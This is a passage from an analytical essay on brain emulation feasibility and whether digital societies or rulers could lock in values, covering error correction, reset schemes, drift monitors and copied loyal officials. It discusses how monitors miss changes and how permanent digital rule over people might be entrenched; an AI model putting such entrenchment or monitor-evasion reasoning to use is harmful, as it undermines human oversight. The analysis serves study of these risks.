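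The comparison with Eon's fly is not exact. The Transmitter reports that Eon joined its components with the same kind of training, but Eon describes connections set by hand and controllers trained separately. In both cases, the part that produces lifelike movement lies outside the connectome. Turaga's wider criticism is that connectome models leave out the physical properties of neurons and the chemicals that modify their signals, so two brains with identical wiring could behave differently.

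Defenders of connectome models reply that movement is the wrong test. Shiu's original model had no body, but when the researchers activated its sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond in a real fly and help it start feeding. The predictions of the visual model that Eon borrowed matched recordings from real flies across dozens of experiments. The post *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation* describes a further check, in which Shiu and colleagues shuffled the strengths of the connections, and concludes that the anatomy alone constrains the simulation quite tightly. A random network might make a virtual fly walk, but there would be no reason to expect it to predict which of a real fly's neurons respond to sugar.

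This is good evidence that wiring carries a lot of information about what a fly's circuits do. But it covers only a few simple functions, and press reports have sometimes exaggerated it. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* credits the 2024 model with 95% accuracy in predicting the motor behaviour of a simulated fly, but that model did not include a body.

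The result may also apply less well to people. Mineault notes that fly brains have similar wiring from one animal to the next, whereas much of what the mammalian cortex does depends on learning. Measurements from thousands of other flies can therefore help fill the gaps in a model of one fly. Measurements from other people could supply the general properties of human neurons, but not the connection strengths that Alice's brain acquired through her own life. A model built that way might work well as a digital person without being a copy of Alice.

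### Could AI do the missing work?

Karnofsky's shortcut is to have AI speed up this research. This will work only if AI becomes able to do research with little human help and can speed up the kind of research that emulation needs.

AI research tools have improved rapidly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists projects in which AI systems produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, ranked hypotheses for new uses of existing drugs, and designed improvements to computer chips. The paper, whose authors are mostly at Google DeepMind, estimates that effective computing power for AI is growing about tenfold a year, which would multiply it ten billion times over a decade. It also says that AI's automation of AI research "has only just begun", that nobody knows when obstacles will slow it down, and that even a superintelligent system might not be able to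 upload human brains.

Most of those examples need only a computer. A computer can check a proof or a program, but testing a theory about neurons may require experiments on real ones. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the main obstacle to better brain models is a shortage of good experimental data, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Ten billion times more computing power would not by itself reveal how strong a synapse is.

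AI can help most with scanning, where it already does much of the work. International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* describes how, in the male fly project, one system filled in the small gaps between slabs of tissue and another traced the neurons. People still had to correct the results. The 44 years of labour come to about half an hour per neuron, at 2,000 hours a year, and FlyWire's 33 person-years for the earlier brain map give almost the same figure. At that rate, proofreading a human brain would take more than 20 million person-years. AI that could proofread as well as a person would remove almost all of this labour, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer methods have already cut key error rates by a factor of ten or more.

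Imaging would remain slow unless AI also helped design much faster microscopes and factories built them in large numbers. This is an engineering problem that greatly accelerated research might solve within years.

Experiments on living tissue are harder to speed up. The Preserving Hope essay predicts that researchers will need countless patch-clamping sessions, in which somebody guides a glass electrode to a single neuron and keeps the cell alive long enough to learn how it turns inputs into outputs. A fly has thousands of cell types to test. Researchers would also have to image flies' brains while the flies walk, groom and follow smells, then check their models against the recordings. AI could choose the most informative experiments and direct robots to run many of them at once, but mice would still need time to learn a maze or to age.

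Janelia next plans to study the whole brain of *Danionella*, a tiny transparent fish with about three times as many neurons as a fly. Texas Public Radio's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026) reports that the centre expects to use AI to analyse the results, but also needs thousands of new tanks and perhaps 100 or more scientists. For now, researchers often have to immobilise the fish, and Janelia's director says that recording their brains while they swim freely will involve "serious engineering challenges".

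Human experiments are also limited because doctors can record from individual neurons only in clinical settings and in very small parts of the brain. Researchers could not ethically switch neurons on and off throughout a healthy person's brain just to calibrate a model. They would have to rely on animals, dead tissue, patients and perhaps neurons grown in a dish. AI might make very good inferences from this evidence, but someone would still have to test them. If each test takes months and its result determines the next one, running more laboratories in parallel saves only part of the time.

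Karnofsky's shortcut could still work. AI might find that most biological detail is unnecessary, or learn from a few well-studied animals how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its appearance. Either discovery could save decades. So far, there is good evidence that the shortcut works for tracing neurons, but much less that it works for determining what they do.

### When could it happen?

Even for small animals, informed estimates differ widely. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* concludes that faithful emulation of brains with fewer than a million neurons is increasingly plausible, potentially within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less. The Preserving Hope essay reports that, before Eon's announcement, much of the fly neuroscience community thought an uploaded fly was probably decades away. The people who wrote the 2025 report know the field well, but they also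 hope to attract people and money to it, and one of them, Shiu, holds equity in Eon.

Eon's goal of emulating a mouse brain by early 2028 looks very unlikely on this evidence. Imaging alone would take about five years by the Wellcome estimate, and current mapping projects aim to cover only 2–3% of a mouse brain. Eon would need a much faster way to scan, or it would have to build its model from an incomplete wiring map, which would fall well short of what Sandberg and Bostrom meant by an emulation.

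The cost of mapping gives a rough idea of when one of the three stages could be reached for humans. The report's summary sheet projects that the cost per neuron will fall from $100 to about $1 by 2030, which would put a human connectome within a budget of $100 billion. The cost has fallen much more slowly so far. It took nearly forty years to drop from about $16,500 in the original worm project to its recent level, halving roughly every five years. At that pace it would reach $1 in about 2060. Even that date may be optimistic, because neurons in mammals are larger and harder to trace than those of a young fish.

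Both dates fall well within this century, which is all that Karnofsky's argument requires. But they are dates for a wiring diagram of a brain, called a connectome. No similar trend shows when researchers will be able to turn a mammal's connectome into a working brain, because nobody has yet done this for a fly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so a large increase in funding could speed up progress considerably.

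Forecasts of "digital minds" in general do not fill this gap, because the term can cover any software with a mind, including AI systems that are not based on brain scans. Someone could reasonably expect those systems soon while doubting that anyone will upload a human before 2100. If Karnofsky is right about how emulation will be developed, the first uploads will appear after AI has transformed research, and other kinds of software may by then have taken over much of the work he imagines uploads doing.

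## Could a digital society be kept from changing?

If someone builds digital people, a founder who wants their society to stay the same must first protect its software from hardware errors. Stray radiation flips bits in memory, disks wear out, and processors occasionally give wrong answers. Karnofsky relies on error correction for this and leaves the details to Riedel's *Value lock-in notes* (2021). Riedel later developed the subject with Finnveden and Shulman.

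### Protecting stored data

The simplest method is to keep several copies of everything and compare them at regular intervals. With three copies, a computer can check each bit once a year and, if one copy differs from the other two, overwrite it with the majority value. An error becomes permanent only if at least two copies of the same bit are corrupted in the same year.

More generally, suppose there are n copies, where n is odd, and each has a probability p of being wrong by the next comparison. If the errors are independent, the probability that the majority is wrong is

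P = Σ C(n,k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n copies are wrong.

Suppose a storage medium is so poor that each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of flipping in a year. With three copies, a majority vote gives the wrong value with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 3 in 10,000 per bit per year. That error rate is far too high for a large archive, but each extra pair of copies makes failure about 25 times less likely. The table shows the effect of adding copies for 10^17 bits (about 12 petabytes) stored for a billion years, with yearly repair.

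| Copies | Chance that the vote on one bit fails in a year | Expected failures among 10^17 bits over a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 10^-2 | 10^24 |
| 3 | 3 × 10^-4 | 3 × 10^22 |
| 11 | 4 × 10^-10 | 4 × 10^16 |
| 21 | 3 × 10^-17 | 3 × 10^9 |
| 31 | 3 × 10^-24 | about 260 |
| 41 | 2 × 10^-31 | 0.00002 |

With 41 copies of 10^17 bits of data, the chance of even one failure in a billion years is about 2 in 100,000. That much data would hold only about four to twelve digital people, at 1 to 3 petabytes for each human-scale brain model. But a larger population would not need many more copies, because another ten would protect about ten million times as much data at the same risk.

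The copies need regular repair. If nobody compared them for a century, each would have about a 43% chance of being wrong, and even a majority vote among all 41 would fail about one time in five.

Real hardware is far more reliable than this. In the online discussion of the paper by Finnveden and colleagues, the economist Philip Trammell asked how much extra storage a petabyte would need to have less than a 1% chance of an error over a billion years. Finnveden used a rough failure rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 × 10^-11 per bit per day. At that rate, a single unrepaired bit would have only a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years. Three copies with daily repair would still leave about a million errors in the petabyte, but five would have about a 99.99% chance of preserving all of it. To allow for larger accidents, he assumed that each storage site had a 0.1% chance of being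 destroyed on any given day. Five sites with five copies each, 25 copies in all, would be enough if any destroyed site were replaced within a day.

Trammell replied that a society using 24/25 of its storage for redundancy might be weaker than its rivals. Even a society without rivals might accept some risk of change in exchange for much more storage. Finnveden answered that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, would need this much protection. This answer works better for a regime that wants to preserve its rulers than for one that wants to restore a whole population to an earlier state.

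More efficient codes would reduce the storage needed for both. A computer can store a few check bits instead of copying every bit, with each check bit calculated from a different group of data bits. If a bit flips, the computer can use the pattern of failed checks to identify which one to correct. For long messages and a 1% error rate, the minimum set by information theory is about 1.09 stored bits for each bit of data, and Finnveden and colleagues note that the best modern codes come close to it. The need for extra storage is therefore unlikely to prevent lock-in.

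Maintaining the hardware is a bigger commitment. No code can recover a file from a disk left untouched until its magnetism fades, so Finnveden's calculation assumes a working civilisation that supplies electricity and replaces hardware before it fails. A society that wanted to keep a file unchanged for a billion years would have to keep producing power and hardware for that long.

### Protecting a running computation

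Errors can also spread while a digital person is running, because each step of the computation uses the results of earlier steps. One wrong value in a simulated neuron could affect many others within a second. If copies of the person were compared only after they finished running, they might differ too much for a majority vote to correct the error.

The solution is to divide the work into short parts and run each part on several separate hardware units. The computer passes only the most common output to the next part. The circuits that select this output can fail too, but engineers can arrange them so that a failure is unlikely to affect many of the units at once.

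Longer computations need more protection against errors, but not much more. The mathematician John von Neumann studied this problem in 1952. If a computation takes w operations, the redundant hardware needed per operation to keep the overall risk of error constant grows in proportion to log w, so the total work grows as w log w. Going from a billion operations to a billion billion would only double the redundancy needed per operation.

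This works because digital computers use discrete values. If a voltage that represents 1 drops a little, the circuit can restore it to exactly 1. In a continuous system, any nearby value might be legitimate, so there is no obvious value to restore. Biological neurons vary continuously, which is one reason nobody could apply these methods to an ordinary brain. A digital simulation of a brain would round its values to whatever precision its makers chose.

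### When all the copies fail together

The calculations so far assume that errors are independent. Suppose the society with 41 copies also faces a one-in-a-million chance each year of an event that corrupts every copy at once. Over a billion years, it should expect about 1,000 such events. Its chance of avoiding them all is e^-1000, or about 1 in 10^434, whereas the risk from ordinary errors is only 2 in 100,000. Even over a million years, the chance of at least one such event is 63%. Adding more copies of the same kind would not reduce this risk.

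To have a 99% chance of lasting a billion years, a digital society would need to keep the risk of a shared failure below about 1 in 100 billion a year. Nobody could establish from experience that the risk was that low, since people have been building electronic computers for less than a century.

Finnveden and colleagues think it is fair to assume that small hardware faults are independent, but not larger events. They argue that larger events are rare and usually noticeable, so operators could restore a damaged site from the others. This is a good answer for earthquakes and fires, but it is less convincing for a bug in the program that counts the votes, or a faulty update that every site installs on the same day, because these could alter the data without any visible accident. Finnveden and colleagues name hacking as their main uncertainty about how much control stability would require. They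 suggest that some hacks might cause worldwide problems only if power were sufficiently centralised.

A careful founder could use several hardware designs, have separate teams write the voting programs, and keep some archives offline. Engineers could also learn from near misses and reduce the risk over time. But then at least the engineers would have to keep learning, which creates a different problem.

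### Intact data and changing minds

Error correction makes sure that a computer stores and runs a program correctly, but it doesn't prevent changes that the program makes while running correctly. Suppose the constitution of a digital society gives each person one vote, and a rich citizen makes a thousand copies of himself. The text of the constitution is intact, but judges have to decide whether each copy is a person, and their answer could change who governs.

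Individual minds can also change without malfunctioning. If a digital person loses her faith after reading a book, her mind is working as it should. According to Finnveden and colleagues, human values change with physical conditions such as hunger, with age, under social pressure, and in response to new information or arguments. In a virtual environment without hunger or bodily ageing, people would still think and influence each other, so their values could still change.

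If a mind stored its goals in a separate file, error correction could protect the file while the rest of the mind kept learning. Finnveden accepts that most of his paper's discussion of value drift would then be unnecessary. But human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking. An upload's values would presumably be the same, so a founder could not preserve them just by locking one part of the upload's mind.

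Karnofsky would use the saved copies to "roll back anything that changes for any reason". This suits an archive, but in a running mind every new memory is also a change to the data, so rolling back everything would prevent the person from remembering anything new. The founder has to decide which changes to undo, because error correction provides no basis for choosing between them.

### How an institution might resist drift

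Finnveden and colleagues propose several ways for an institution to keep its aims constant even if its members' values sometimes change. They write mainly about newly designed AI systems, but most of the methods would also work on digital people.

One way to prevent change is to consult the founder. The institution stores a copy of the founder's mind without running it. When a hard case comes up, staff start a fresh copy, explain the situation, record the ruling and shut the copy down. Each copy could answer questions that no written constitution anticipated, and would have had almost no time to drift from the founder's original views.

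A founder saved in 2100 and woken a million years later to judge a dispute might still need years of study to understand it. At 1,000 times human speed, a year of study would take less than nine hours, so the delay would be short. But the more the judge learns, the less it resembles the founder who went into storage, and whoever briefs the judge could influence the verdict.

To reduce this influence, the institution could start many copies, present the evidence to each in a different order, and let some of them advise on how to brief the others. If their verdicts depended on the order, something would have gone wrong. Staff could also describe an experienced copy's views to a fresh one and treat a horrified reaction as a warning. Finnveden and colleagues point out that good decisions often sound terrible in summary, so the fresh copy would need to be very sure before objecting, which would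 probably let small changes through.

For routine work that needs little memory of earlier cases, the institution could reset people often, as in the example of the em surgeon. Frequent resets would not suit a diplomat or a scientist, whose work depends on years of accumulated knowledge. For those roles, the institution could look for the smallest change to a trusted mind that gives it the necessary skill, test the result, and use that version as the new starting point. But some skills come only from long experience, which might also change a person's values. Finnveden and colleagues also warn that frequent resets would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds. Some AI systems might not be harmed by them, but digital people in the central case are human minds.

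Majority votes can correct random drift. If each of 11 copies has an independent 10% chance of misjudging a case, the majority will be wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. As with stored bits, this depends on the errors being independent, but copies of one person share that person's blind spots. If a bad argument would persuade nine out of ten of them, the majority will accept it 99.97% of the time. Giving the copies different life experiences would make their errors less alike, but would also make the copies less like the original.

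The institution could also have supervisors who are less involved in the work. A researcher might spend ten years on a problem, while copies of the same person who had spent only a few days on it approved or rejected each result. The supervisors might notice a dangerous change in the researcher without hearing the arguments that caused it. This would slow research, and the supervisors might reject a sound discovery because they did not know enough to follow it. Whether they could detect deliberate disloyalty is a separate question.

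Institutions can also drift when their members keep the same values but interpret the rules differently. Finnveden and colleagues therefore favour having central judges interpret complicated goals. Local officials would only have to follow these judges and ask about unfamiliar cases. Several sets of judges could settle their disagreements before issuing a ruling, so that no single fault would mislead everyone.

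Distance would limit this. A settlement 50 light-years away would wait a century for an answer, and people there who ran at 1,000 times human speed would experience that as 100,000 years. Remote settlements would therefore need their own judges. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the settlements could carry identical rules for resolving any differences when they met again. Even if the rules survived unchanged, judges who had been apart that long might interpret them differently.

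### Banning dangerous ideas

If arguments can change values, an institution trying to prevent such change could stop people from thinking about certain questions. It could start by banning any idea that had already caused trouble, then forbid philosophy in general. At the extreme, it could halt all technological and social change so that nobody ever faced a situation the founders had not considered.

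In the discussion of the paper, the computer engineer Wei Dai doubted that a partial ban could work. He imagined a civilisation committed to producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds a seemingly convincing argument that a new design would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. But the argument relies on a flaw in reasoning that is common throughout the civilisation, and the new design produces something other than pleasure. The civilisation then no longer serves its official value, even though nobody has abandoned it. Dai did not see how anyone could build a filter that reliably blocked all such reasoning, especially since new technology often raises new philosophical questions.

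Finnveden replied that a civilisation could keep itself from changing "by being unreasonably conservative". Most of its AI systems would do narrow jobs, a few would work on engineering, and none would do anything resembling ethics. He added that this seemed like a bad idea. Dai accepted that lock-in was feasible with extreme sacrifices, but thought the size of those sacrifices was the more important question. He argued that if the only reliable method wasted 99% of the future's potential value, people should know that before they heard that lock-in was feasible.

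This criticism is fair, but it would do little to deter a dictator who cares only about staying in power. Such a ruler may be happy to give up philosophy and even economic growth. These losses matter much more to founders who want to preserve a good society, because the freedom to discover mistakes may be one of the things that makes it good.

A ban would also affect which values could be locked in. Finnveden and colleagues allow that societies might eventually converge on similar values if they reflect deeply enough, wherever they started. If so, only societies that refused to reflect could permanently keep very different values.

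Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate almost all the internal drift it wanted to. They are less certain of this than of the claims about storage, and admit they cannot "knowably identify and exclude all possible sources of drift". They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years and is willing to stagnate completely. Digital people are a harder case than AI systems designed for stability. Finnveden and colleagues note that humans show many unnecessary forms of drift, and removing these from an upload would require knowing how to edit it.

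### A society that resets itself

Karnofsky's resetting environment seems to avoid these difficulties because the citizens can think whatever they like between resets. He offers it only as one hypothetical route to stability.

The society's founders first have to define which changes are forbidden. A rule that a particular person must remain president could fail to stop a chief of staff from gradually taking over every decision while the president keeps his title. If the rule protects a religion, the founders have to decide whether it covers the scriptures, the number of believers or what the believers mean by their words. A narrow definition leaves society free to change in ways it doesn't cover, but a broad enough definition to prevent this will also forbid many harmless events. The founders also have to decide whether anyone may correct the definition later. Their mistakes are permanent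 unless someone has that power, but anyone who has it can also end the lock-in.

The software then has to recognise a forbidden change when it happens. A monitor intelligent enough to judge whether a religion's meaning had changed might itself drift, so it too would need to be reset, supervised or replaced with fresh copies. If the monitor checked the society once a day and raised a false alarm one time in 10,000, it would needlessly erase the citizens' recent history about once every 27 years.

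Resetting does not remove whatever caused the change. If the software restored everything exactly and supplied the same inputs, the society would repeat the same events and reach the same forbidden result endlessly. To avoid this, the operator would have to alter something before each rerun.

But rerunning history favours changes that the monitor misses. Suppose the monitor detects nine in ten important changes, so that each century has a 90% chance of no important change, a 9% chance of a detected one and a 1% chance of a missed one. Whenever the monitor detects a change, the century starts again and takes a different course. Of the centuries that are not rerun, 1 in 91 on average contains a missed change. After 100 such centuries, there is about a two-thirds chance that at least one important change has gone undetected.

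The operator could avoid relying on detection by resetting everyone every hundred years, whatever had happened. No change could then build up for longer than a century. Over a billion years, the citizens would live through ten million versions of the same century. This is probably the most stable arrangement available, but the population would never learn anything that took longer than a century to discover.

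The outside world would keep changing. If the software took Alice back forty years, an old friend she called outside would remember forty years that she did not. The citizens' records of contracts and debts with outsiders would no longer match the outsiders' records, and any outside calendar would reveal the reset. The operator would have to cut the citizens off or invent a false outside world for them.

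Someone also has to replace the hardware, find energy and watch for attacks. If these caretakers reset along with everyone else, their knowledge will become outdated. Formation Research uses this point in a proposal for preventing lock-in. A restart would return a digital ruler's goals to an earlier state that no longer fitted the world, and others might then escape its control. The proposal assumes the ruler cannot redesign itself to avoid the restart.

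Caretakers who do not reset can keep up with events, but their values can also drift. The citizens' world might then stay the same for a very long time, but only as long as the caretakers still wanted it to. A resetting environment therefore still needs the other safeguards, though it confines the problem to a smaller group of people, who may be easier to supervise than a whole society.

### Disasters, the Sun and the end of resources

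Even a society with no internal drift would face natural disasters. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the existential risk to humanity from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century. That equals one in a million per year, the same rate as the shared failure in the earlier example. At that rate, a society would have about a 37% chance of lasting a million years and essentially no chance of lasting a billion.

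Finnveden and colleagues expect a digital civilisation to be much safer from natural disasters than humanity is. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humanity mainly because they can throw up enough dust to block sunlight for years and kill crops. Computers could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust settled. Biological diseases would not infect them, and an accidental computer virus would have trouble evolving, because error correction would remove most of the random copying errors that evolution needs. A large enough asteroid could melt the Earth's surface, but such impacts are far rarer than impacts like the one that killed the dinosaurs, and future technology could probably deflect them.

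These arguments make it plausible that the society could last millions of years. To have a 99% chance of lasting a billion years, however, it would need to cut the yearly risk from all such events to about 1/100,000 of Ord's figure. It would probably have to spread beyond Earth so that no single disaster could reach every copy.

A digital society would eventually have to leave Earth to survive. Scientists expect all complex life on Earth to die out in one to two billion years, as the Sun grows brighter, and the Sun to swallow the planet in seven to eight billion. Computers might survive in places too hot for plants and animals, but not inside a star. A society that stopped all technological progress before it could leave Earth would therefore be destroyed with the planet, if not sooner. Finnveden and colleagues think a few nearby solar systems would be enough for survival, so the founders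 could let the society develop space travel first and ban further progress afterwards. They would have to keep the society stable in the meantime.

Other civilisations might also interfere. Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, argues that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would meet expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so its rule could not be assumed to last forever. This estimate depends on uncertain models of how common such civilisations are. But a society locked in for a billion years would still easily meet the usual definitions of lock-in.

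The last limit is energy. Digital people need it to think and computers need it to correct errors, so both processes must stop when the accessible energy runs out. Stars and other sources could supply a civilisation for trillions of years. Finnveden and colleagues are more cautious about such long periods, because the universe is only about 13 billion years old and people have studied it scientifically for only a few centuries. Leaving aliens aside, they still think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, though they regard only the weaker claim that the probability is at least 20% as fairly robustly supported.

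## Could rulers outlast death, succession and disloyal officials?

Very few regimes have lasted long enough for asteroid impacts to be a serious risk. People usually ended them first, by invading, rebelling, refusing to carry out orders, or inheriting power and using it for different ends. A ruler who wanted to govern a digital society for a million years would have to prevent all four.

### How dictatorships have ended

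Finnveden and colleagues distinguish two kinds of revolt. In the first, essential supporters of the regime, such as the army or the security forces, stage a coup or let someone else stage one. In the second, rebels win even though those supporters stay loyal. Dictators have to fear the first kind because nobody can police a country alone.

One dictatorship often replaces another. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) compiled data on 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010, and noted that about half of all regime changes were from one autocracy to another. A country can therefore remain a dictatorship for generations while its rulers and official beliefs change several times.

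*When Dictators Die*, by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, concludes that a dictator's death in office rarely creates an opening for change. According to a summary of the study, *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), 79 dictators died in office between 1946 and 2012, and the regime survived the following year in 87% of cases, a higher share than after other kinds of exit, such as coups. This is partly because the people who remove a living dictator often want to remove the regime too. Frantz also points out that dictators who die in office tend to leave behind elites with strong reasons to carry on as before. A researcher interviewed in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) put the survival rate at about 80% even in personalist dictatorships, where power centres on one individual.

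At those odds, a regime would probably survive one succession but not many. If each ruler's death carried an independent 13% risk of ending the regime, it would have about a 25% chance of surviving ten deaths and about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving a hundred. With a death every 20 years, a hundred deaths would take only 2,000 years.

A regime can also survive while its aims change. The pharaoh Akhenaten, whom Finnveden and colleagues mention, suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten and built monuments with names like "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After he died, Egypt still had pharaohs, but the old religion gradually returned and people demolished many of the monuments.

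The economist Bryan Caplan thinks communist states had the same weakness. In a 2008 chapter on totalitarianism, he argued that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. His main evidence, extracted in Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, is that the Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. He adds that a totalitarian state with freer rivals cannot simply shield its future leaders from foreign influence. They need to know about the outside world to keep up with it, but what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. He concludes that the most dangerous technology would be "anything that helps solve the problem of succession". Still, on Econlib (2008), he gave only a 5% probability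 that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more.

Caplan's argument is compatible with the statistics on dictators' deaths, which count whether the regime survived. The Soviet and Chinese Communist parties stayed in power after Stalin and Mao died, so both regimes count as survivors, even though neither party kept to its dead leader's policies.

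### What ending ageing would add

Sandberg tried to measure how much longer dictators would rule if they did not age. He described the result in a podcast interview, *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (2018) by Wiblin and Harris. Using databases of political leaders, he fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard statistical method for studying how long something lasts. In its simplest form, the model is

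h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx),

where h(t) is the risk that a ruler who has held office for t years is about to lose it, h₀(t) is the part of that risk that depends on time in office, x is the ruler's age, and β measures how steeply the risk rises with age. To see what would happen without ageing, a researcher can hold x constant while t increases and recalculate how long rulers last. Sandberg found that they would stay in power for four more years on average, compared with about twelve or more at present.

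He explained that new dictators are in great danger because they have many enemies. The risk falls as they get rid of their competitors, then slowly rises again, partly because they age. Relatively few die at home in bed, and most are removed by the people around them, who also want power and may get tired of waiting for it. If the ruler were never going to die, those people would have even less reason to wait, and a model based on mortal rulers would not capture this.

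An average of 12 years in power corresponds roughly to an 8% yearly risk of losing power, and an average of 16 years to about 6%, so ending ageing would remove only about a quarter of the risk. At a constant 6.25% a year, an ageless dictator would have about a 0.2% chance of ruling for a century. Abolishing term limits can make a bigger difference. *Render unto Caesar just a little bit longer*, an analysis of leaders and constitutions from 1875 to 2015, finds that would-be authoritarian presidents who remove term limits stay in power more than 40% longer, though presidents able to remove them were probably in a strong position already.

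Sandberg gave no margin of error in the interview, and in 2022 Finnveden and colleagues said the results were still to be published. The average also doesn't show how the gain is distributed, which matters most for lock-in. A gain of four years might mean that every ruler lasts about four years longer, or that 19 in 20 gain nothing and the twentieth gains 80 years. The researcher interviewed by Meduza said that once personalist rulers have held office for 20 years, death becomes the main way they leave it. Ending ageing would help these rulers far more than the average dictator, and one of them could be enough to lock in a society.

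Caplan believed there was an 80% chance that an ageless Stalin would still have been ruling Russia in 2018, 65 years after his death. That implies a yearly risk of losing power of about 0.34%, roughly an eighteenth of the risk for Sandberg's average ageless dictator. Stalin had ruled for decades and killed many of his rivals, so he was presumably much safer than average, but nobody can say whether he was 18 times safer.

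Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Longer lives are one of the explanations Nyrup considers. If this is right, ageing may limit dictators more now than in earlier decades.

Karnofsky lists death first among the reasons no regime has been permanent. Sandberg's estimate suggests that ending death would do little for a typical ruler who still depended on ambitious human colleagues. Over thousands of years it would matter much more, because even a secure regime would otherwise face many successions. A permanent ruler would need to overcome both death and dependence on such colleagues, and digital people might offer a way to replace the colleagues too.

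### Officials copied from one trusted mind

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how an organisation might create a "superorganism", a group of related emulations each willing to sacrifice itself for their shared aims. The organisation would save the state of a promising emulated person and exhaustively test copies of it, using psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software. It would then make as many copies as it needed. Each would work for a short time before being replaced by a fresh copy from the same saved state, so none would have long enough to change its mind.

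Shulman calculates that a government could have one such copy for each of its other residents. It could fill its army, bureaucracy and police with officials who all held the same views and watched everyone closely. He points out that these officials could uphold a liberal democratic constitution just as well as a permanent totalitarian state.

The plan depends on copies accepting their own deletion. Some might think they survive as long as another copy with nearly the same memories and character carries on, a view Shulman connects with the philosopher Derek Parfit. On that view, replacing an emulation with a copy saved the night before is no worse than forgetting an evening out. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death for her country, especially if other copies could take over their projects. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned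 towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. But he notes that the question was about a single successor, and the result does not show that people would willingly die for another copy already living its own life.

An employer would not need most people to accept deletion. According to *Book Review*, Hanson predicts in *The Age of Em* that ems will be unusually relaxed about it, because those who are will volunteer for short jobs that end in deletion and the others will be outcompeted. As an extreme example of what could follow, the review describes a retirement plan in which thousands of copies pool their savings, then all but one, chosen at random, disappear and leave the survivor rich.

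Shulman expects superorganisms to have large economic advantages. They could give every short task to a fresh copy of a rested worker, as the hospital does with its em surgeon, which might multiply output severalfold. They could also try different kinds of training on thousands or millions of copies, build the next generation from the best performers, and delete the rest. Because the members share an aim, they would not drive down the price of their skills by making unlicensed copies of themselves. If competition had pushed wages to the cost of running an emulation, even a modest advantage would let a superorganism outbid more self-concerned emulations for the hardware they needed to live.

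Regulation might prevent this within one country, but a country that allowed superorganisms could grow much faster than its neighbours and might fight more readily. Shulman imagines two powers, one of superorganisms and one of self-concerned individuals. Either could destroy the other in a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. Each self-concerned individual would therefore face a 90% chance of death, while the superorganisms could replace their losses once they had built new hardware, so they might consider the attack worthwhile. He concludes that superorganisms would tend to predominate unless global governance controlled the competition, and that they could also make such governance easier to create.

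### Hanson's objections

In his 2011 reply, Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubted that shared values are as easy to achieve or as useful as Shulman supposed. He observed that in both biology and human organisations, values tend to match more closely within small units, such as a brain or a team, than within a species or a nation. Parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, and finding and removing the resulting differences in values may take a lot of effort. Even people who want the same thing can coordinate badly.

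Hanson also argued that relying on fresh copies of one central mind would greatly reduce innovation. If one copy becomes an excellent engineer and another an excellent negotiator, there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned, and a single copy trained to do both jobs may be worse than either specialist. Evolution has already adapted human minds to work in strongly loyal teams, so he suspected that selecting for extreme loyalty would make them worse at something else, such as thinking flexibly.

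Hanson thought that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains Shulman expected from superorganisms. An em could agree before copying that each copy would start with certain resources and that its life would end when it could no longer pay to continue. This would require some selection for people who accept such terms peacefully, but much less than it takes to produce devotion to a superorganism. Hanson conceded that copies of one intensively trained em might take all the jobs in a category, and that these copies would coordinate a little better. He saw no reason for such coordination to extend to an entire civilisation.

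*The Age of Em* gives these groups of copies a larger role. The *Book Review* quotes Hanson calling a copy clan "a natural candidate unit for finance, reproduction, legal, liability, and political representation". A clan could help a ruler who came from it, but it could also become a ruler's rival. Its members would already share an identity, money and a way of making decisions.

Hanson's objections weaken Shulman's claim that superorganisms would win in a competitive market. They do less to weaken the claim that a ruler could build one, because a ruler who already dominates everyone else can tolerate inefficient officials. Contracts would also be less useful to such a ruler than to a company, whose workers can enforce an agreement in court. An absolute ruler controls the courts and can break any promise. If officials could force him to keep a promise, they could probably force him to do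 other things.

### A thousand officials for a century

Suppose a 60-year-old dictator makes 1,000 digital copies of himself, appoints them to run ministries, courts and police stations, and lets each live for a subjective century. From the start, every copy would remember seizing power, even though only the original would still rule the country.

Whether a dictator's copies start out loyal depends on what he wanted. If he cares most about a religion, they all want that religion to prevail, but if he cares most about ruling, each copy wants to rule. Finnveden and colleagues identify this as a problem with brain emulations, because humans partly pursue aims that refer to themselves, and copies could come into conflict when each seeks its own happiness. Some of these aims are easy to satisfy together, since every copy could have a virtual palace with few resources. But they could not all hold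 supreme power, and if hardware ran short, they would also compete to stay alive.

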